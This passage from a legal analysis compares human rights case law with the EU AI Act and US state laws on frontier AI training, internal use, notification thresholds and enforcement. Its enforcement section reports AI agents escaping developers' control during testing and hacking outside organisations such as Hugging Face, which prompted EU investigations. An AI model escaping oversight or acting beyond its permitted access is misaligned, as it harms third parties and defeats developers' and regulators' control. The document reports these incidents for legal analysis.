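Other human rights bodies are less restrictive. Verfassungsblog's *States' Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) contrasts the European Court's approach with that of the Inter-American Court and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which have both accepted that a state can have jurisdiction over people abroad when activities under its control harm them. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 also includes this idea. But none of these bodies would help the residents against the United States, which has ratified neither the American Convention on Human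 Rights nor the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee.

A government might have a better case than its citizens do. Under customary law, states must prevent significant harm to the environment of other states. For greenhouse gases, the International Court of Justice regards this as a duty owed to the whole international community, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. In principle, a government could therefore object before its own population suffered. But a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic is not environmental damage in the usual sense, so the Court would have to extend the duty. The United States also withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so another state could sue it there only with its consent or under a treaty that allows it.

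### Where the climate comparison breaks down

In the Swiss case, the Court could treat the danger as an established fact because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, had linked warming to deaths from heat, and no government in the case disputed its findings. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration accepted that catastrophic harm from frontier AI was possible, but there is no comparable agreement about how likely it is or what would cause it. The UN's new scientific panel on AI might eventually produce findings that courts could rely on in the same way, if governments accept them.

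The judges also had a target, because states had undertaken in the Paris Agreement to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C. The International Court of Justice considers this the treaty's primary temperature goal, according to IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action*. The target allowed the European Court to be strict about aims while leaving states considerable freedom over methods. Switzerland could choose between carbon taxes and building standards, for example, but it had to set a limit on its emissions.

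No treaty sets an acceptable probability of catastrophe or a worldwide limit on training compute, so a court hearing a case about AI would probably have to give the government wide freedom to choose its aims as well as its methods.

Judge Tim Eicke dissented from the main findings in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, even though the Court had climate science and a target to rely on. He agreed that climate change was urgent but thought the majority had invented a right that the European Convention on Human Rights does not contain. He also doubted that the Court was equipped for the task, since a UN review of Switzerland's emissions data had taken 21 experts in six specialist areas and the Court has no such team. This doubt would be harder to answer in a case about AI, where much of the evidence is on a company's servers and some of it may be a military or commercial secret.

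AI should be easier for a court than climate change in one respect. Ending emissions means changing how a whole country travels, heats its homes and grows its food, and judges are reluctant to interfere with choices on that scale. A state that had to supervise frontier training would deal with only a few companies and sites, and an order to examine one company's model would be a fairly light burden.

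### What a court could order

The residents could not expect the European Court to stop the training run. Its judgments mainly declare whether a state has violated someone's rights. The state chooses how to remedy a violation, supervised by the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments. Switzerland had to pay €80,000 in costs, but the judges said the issues were too complex for them to prescribe specific measures. The Court can request interim measures in an emergency, but it does so mostly to prevent deportations and extraditions.

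The Court was more specific with Italy. Its notice, *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), lists a comprehensive strategy for the polluted area, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform. Italy has two years from the date the judgment became final to introduce them. The residents could similarly ask for a government plan for frontier AI, inspectors independent of the developers, and a public register of large training runs.

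They could also ask for a risk assessment before training begins. In its notice on the Norwegian case, *Judgment concerning Norway* (2025), the European Court says a state must carry out an "adequate, timely and comprehensive" environmental assessment in good faith, using the best available science. But the Court accepted that Norway could postpone part of the assessment, because people could still challenge the project before extraction was authorised.

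A government would be wrong to use this ruling to let the company train its model now and assess it before release. Norway lost little by delaying its assessment, because oil that stays underground does not warm the planet. But a trained model can be dangerous long before its release, so a timely assessment would have to start before the training run, with further tests during training and before internal use.

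Norway's duty to assess applied to an official decision about whether to grant licences. The state in the example makes no decision about the training run, because its law does not require the company to ask for permission. The residents would first have to persuade the Court that frontier training is a dangerous activity that the state must license or supervise.

Claimants may find it easier to win access to information. Under the European Court's case law, people must have access to the conclusions of relevant studies so that they can judge the risks to their health and lives. If a threat is imminent, the authorities may have to warn those affected immediately. In the climate case, however, the Court described the duty to inform as a duty to release information that public authorities hold. A government that has never examined a frontier model has nothing to release, so an order to publish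 would achieve little without an order to investigate. The state could also reasonably withhold some results, such as the prompts that made a model explain how to produce a pathogen.

### How long it takes

Human rights cases can take years, whereas the training run in the example takes ten weeks. The Norwegian groups challenged licences issued in 2016 and lost in the country's Supreme Court in December 2020 and in Strasbourg in October 2025, according to the Norwegian Human Rights Institution's *ECtHR finds no violation in climate case against Norway*. The Italian applicants complained in 2014 and waited until 2025 for a judgment. The European Court took three years and seven months to rule that the young people in *Duarte Agostinho* should have gone to the national courts first. If the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, it increases about 300-fold in that time.

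Governments can be slow to act even after losing a case. The Committee of Ministers asked Switzerland for another report in 2026 because it had still not done enough to implement the 2024 judgment, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*. Judge Eicke had warned of this kind of delay. He also pointed out that governments have often replaced a law by the time the Court rules on it, and feared that litigation would distract them from acting.

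A ruling on one model would almost certainly come too late to affect that model, but a ruling that a state must have a system for assessing frontier models could remain useful for decades, as the Court's judgments on dangerous industries have. The residents would have the best chance of a quick decision from a national judge, who in many countries can issue an urgent order within days. But they would have to know about the training run in time to ask for one, and the company has no duty to disclose it.

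## Whether one law can protect rights and regulate training

A court can tell a government to supervise frontier training, but a legislature has to write the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, is the best test of whether one statute can regulate training and protect people's rights. It names fundamental rights among its aims and places extra duties on companies that train models above a compute threshold. The Union has also declared under the Convention that it carries out the treaty through this Act.

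The Act does the two jobs in separate parts, which have different triggers and timetables and bind different people.

### The rules for uses of AI

Most of the Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or assess asylum claims.

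The Act protects rights most visibly in Article 27, which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public authorities must complete one before using a high-risk system, as must companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or set insurance prices, according to a legal commentary on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The organisation describes how it will use the system, whom the system could affect and how, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It then notifies the regulator of the results.

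Unlike HUDERIA, this assessment is compulsory, but the duty falls on the organisation that uses a finished system. In the running example, the company would not have to carry out an assessment for training its model, but a welfare office that later used the model to decide claims would.

Nobody has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 27. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. The Omnibus also strengthened rights protection in one respect, by banning AI systems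 that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent.

The rules for the largest models kept their original date, so the Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to enforce the training rules since August 2026. That is 16 months before anyone must assess how a high-risk system affects human rights.

### The rules for the largest models

The second part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Such a model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the model in the example used 12 times that amount. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

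A company can contest the label, but it has to supply the evidence. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company can't rely on its safeguards, because a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

Under the guidelines, a company must also count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, including data it discarded. It can leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, and training a larger "parent" model whose abilities it copies into a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A company could therefore keep a huge model to itself and sell a distilled version that might fall below the threshold.

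Exploratory research doesn't count either if it improves training only through "lessons learnt by humans". The guidelines don't explain how to treat the same research when an AI model does it, as in the running example.

The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) sets the main duties. A company must evaluate its model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, sale or use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft and attack.

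### When the duties begin

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the current text of the Act's notification rule, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission expects companies to estimate the total computing power before training begins, because it reasons that they reserve the chips before starting a run of this size.

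The company in the example knows from the outset that its run will take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so its notice would be due at about the time the run starts. Even if it had not foreseen this, the notice would be due by the end of the third week, because its chips would pass 10^25 FLOP on the sixth day. About seven weeks of training would then be left.

The notice must state the amount of compute and how the company estimated it. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% and does not send anyone to the data centre to check the figure. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk, though it can withhold trade secrets.

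The Commission considers that a model's "lifecycle" begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and that the company must assess systemic risk continuously from then on. That duty would cover training, testing and internal use.

The Act itself gives this view less support. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July changes kept this exclusion. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says the duties apply once a model is on the market. The Act also defines a "provider" as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so a company with no model on the market is arguably not a provider yet.

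The Commission nevertheless has a good argument, because a duty to notify as soon as a company learns that its model *will* cross the threshold would make little sense if every duty began at release. The most sensible reading is that a company that intends to sell its model in the Union must comply from the start of training. If it released the model without having complied, the Commission could penalise it for the earlier failures.

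The Convention addresses development retrospectively in a similar way, but the AI Act adds a numerical threshold, a deadline and a fine. The Act shares the Convention's weakness, because a company's earlier duties may lose their legal basis if it decides never to release the model. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the Union's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### Purely internal use

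Recital 97 exempts a company that uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's guidelines accordingly treat internal use as placing the model on the market if it fails the first condition or affects the rights of people in the Union. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this.

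If the engineers in the example use the model to write most of the code for a chatbot that the company sells in Europe, the model is probably essential to that service, and the Act applies. If they use it only for research on the successor, the first condition is harder to apply because the successor is not yet a product.

The second condition would bring the model under the Act if it searched European customers' conversations for training data. It is much less clear whether a small chance of catastrophe "affects" anyone's right to life. The Convention raises the same difficulty.

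Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, looks for a broader route. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers rarely use a bare model. They use a system built around it, such as a coding agent with access to the company's files.
2. The Act covers companies that put AI systems into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
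3. Under recital 97, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service.
4. A company that gives a coding agent to its engineers in Paris has therefore placed the underlying model on the market.

Pistillo also thinks the Act could apply if the engineers worked in California and sent the results to colleagues in the Union.

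The Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but Pistillo reads this narrowly. Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research differently, and European chemicals law draws a similar line, defining scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception, but not a frontier model that a company uses to help train its next product. The analogy is imperfect because no one has defined an equivalent threshold for AI, and Pistillo concedes that some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the particle physics laboratory CERN.

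Pistillo's route is plausible, but if every internal coding agent counted as placing its model on the market, the two conditions in recital 97 would have almost no effect. At one point Pistillo cites the guidelines' example of "internal processes" without those conditions, which makes the example look more favourable to the argument than it is.

The Act therefore probably covers the months of internal use in the example if the company later releases the model in Europe, or if its European products already depend on it. The Act probably does not cover a company that trains a model in the United States, uses it there only for research and never offers it to Europeans. Pistillo also considers the question open.

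The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the use must be exclusive, a model with both civilian and military customers stays within the Act, much as it does under the Convention.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a more detailed code of practice. Companies can sign it and use it to show that they comply. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, applies to models with systemic risk.

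The chapter goes further into development than the Act does. As Pistillo points out, signatories must assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle and may "only proceed with the development" or use of the model if they find the risks acceptable. This is the closest European AI law comes to requiring a company to stop, but the company itself decides which risks are acceptable.

Signatories must also give the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, a report on each model. The report covers how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months. The internal work in the example would have to appear in that report. However, the report is normally due when the company releases the model, and the work may be over by then.

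The chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fundamental rights appear in a longer list of matters to consider. The chapter also treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and can expect more questions. The Commission originally had the power to give a code general validity throughout the Union, but the Omnibus, which describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", removed that power.

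### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

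The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

It has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Omnibus calls on the Commission to provide enough permanent experts, but leaves the number to be decided in the budget.

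The first real test came in July, when OpenAI's escaped agents hacked several victims, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Union had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told companies to get their models under control and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them.

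By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the law reaches.

The answer may depend on whether the model was already on sale, because the exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only development before release. Even before release, the exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape may not qualify. That would be perverse, since a company that deliberately tested an agent on the internet would have more duties than one that lost control of it.

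If the Act does apply, its protection of rights is useful because a "serious incident" includes a breach of European law that protects fundamental rights, such as data protection law. An agent that read Europeans' private files could therefore cause a reportable incident even if it injured nobody.

No fine or recall appears to have followed so far. A recall would have no effect on the company in the example while its model is unreleased. The Commission could ask the company to reduce the risk, and a court might accept that this includes pausing the work, but the guidelines mention no power to halt a training run.

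### Where the training rules come from

The Act's vocabulary comes mostly from product safety law. Companies "place" models "on the market", and the Commission can "recall" them. The guidelines explain these terms by referring to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on European product rules.

The legal basis supports the same conclusion, though less strongly than it appears to. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market, and the Omnibus cites the same article. But the Union has no general power to legislate on human rights, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights does not give it one, so legislators who cared only about rights would probably still have had to use Article 114.

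The Commission's first proposal for the Act, in April 2021, already aimed to protect fundamental rights and regulated high-risk uses, but it had no rules for general-purpose models. Governments and the European Parliament added those later, and negotiators agreed on the compute threshold in December 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The aim of protecting rights had been in the draft for more than two years without leading to a rule on training. The Convention cannot explain the rule either, because the Union adopted the Act before the Convention opened for signature.

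Rights did influence what the training rules protect. The Act defines systemic risk partly by its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The European Commission also counts loss of control over a model as a systemic risk. The training rules look like product safety rules that legislators wrote in response to more capable models, with human rights among the several interests they protect.

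This origin helps explain why release matters so much in the Act. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down a European ban on most tobacco advertising because the predecessor of Article 114 gave no general power to regulate the market. A company might similarly challenge European rules for a model it never intended to sell.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have regulated frontier developers without relying on human rights. Their laws are about catastrophe.

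California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. As Pistillo notes, the law also expressly requires them to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models. They must send the state summaries of those assessments, normally every three months.

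New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). After passing the law, New York amended it to follow California's closely but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
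| Revenue threshold for main duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Main risk covered | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as California |
| Internal use | Covered if essential to a product or if it affects rights; otherwise disputed | Expressly covered | Expressly covered |
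| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
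| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main innovation is to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. No other state had required such audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). An outside auditor could check whether a company follows its published framework, which readers cannot tell from the framework itself.

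California's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than its numerical thresholds alone would make it. The model must contribute to the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so it too has an exception for national security work.

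In the running example, SB 53 would apply as soon as training began, even if the company never released the model. The state might receive two or three summaries during the months of training and internal use. But the company would write them, and California could not suspend the model if it objected to their contents.

The higher American threshold is also easier to avoid. If the company cut its training data from 20 trillion tokens to 16 trillion, the run would take

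6 × 10^12 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is just below California's threshold, but later fine-tuning also counts and could push the total over it. The smaller run would still be more than nine times the European threshold.

The penalties differ even more. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum is $600 million. California's is $1 million per violation, which would matter little to a company that size, so its law depends more on publicity and on whistleblowers, whom it protects from retaliation.

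The European law also covers any company that offers its model in the Union, including a Chinese one. It can therefore regulate developers whose governments have joined no AI treaty, as long as they want European customers.

### What difference the rights wording makes

The state laws regulate developers before release without mentioning human rights, but the AI Act shows that a law that protects rights can also contain a compute threshold. How early each law applies depends mostly on whom it makes responsible. California regulates whoever trains a model, while the EU regulates whoever places one on the market.

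The European law's references to rights widen its scope in places. Because of them, the law applies to some internal uses that would otherwise be exempt, and some incidents are reportable even if nobody dies. They also cover harm that California's definition omits, such as a model manipulating millions of voters without injuring anyone.

But rights can also justify an exemption. According to recital 25, the Act "should respect freedom of science", which is one reason it gives for excluding research done before release. Freedom of science hardly requires such a broad exclusion for companies. California's law has no equivalent, but its threshold is so high that nearly all researchers still fall below it.

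None of these laws caps training compute, though several of the proposed treaties would. The European, Californian and New York laws let a company start a training run without permission. Illinois adds an audit of the developer, but the audit is not a licence to train. Legislators have so far gone no further than notification, disclosure and checks, whether they set out to protect rights, make products safe or prevent catastrophe.

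The Union's law on medicine, like the Oviedo Convention, already goes further. Under its 2014 regulation on clinical trials, researchers need authorisation before they test a new drug on people. The regulation puts the rights and safety of those people ahead of all other interests, and its legal basis is Article 114 and a power over public health. One European law can therefore protect rights and license research on an unreleased product. A licence for frontier training could follow the same pattern, but its drafters would have to explain why a company should need one for a model it may never sell.
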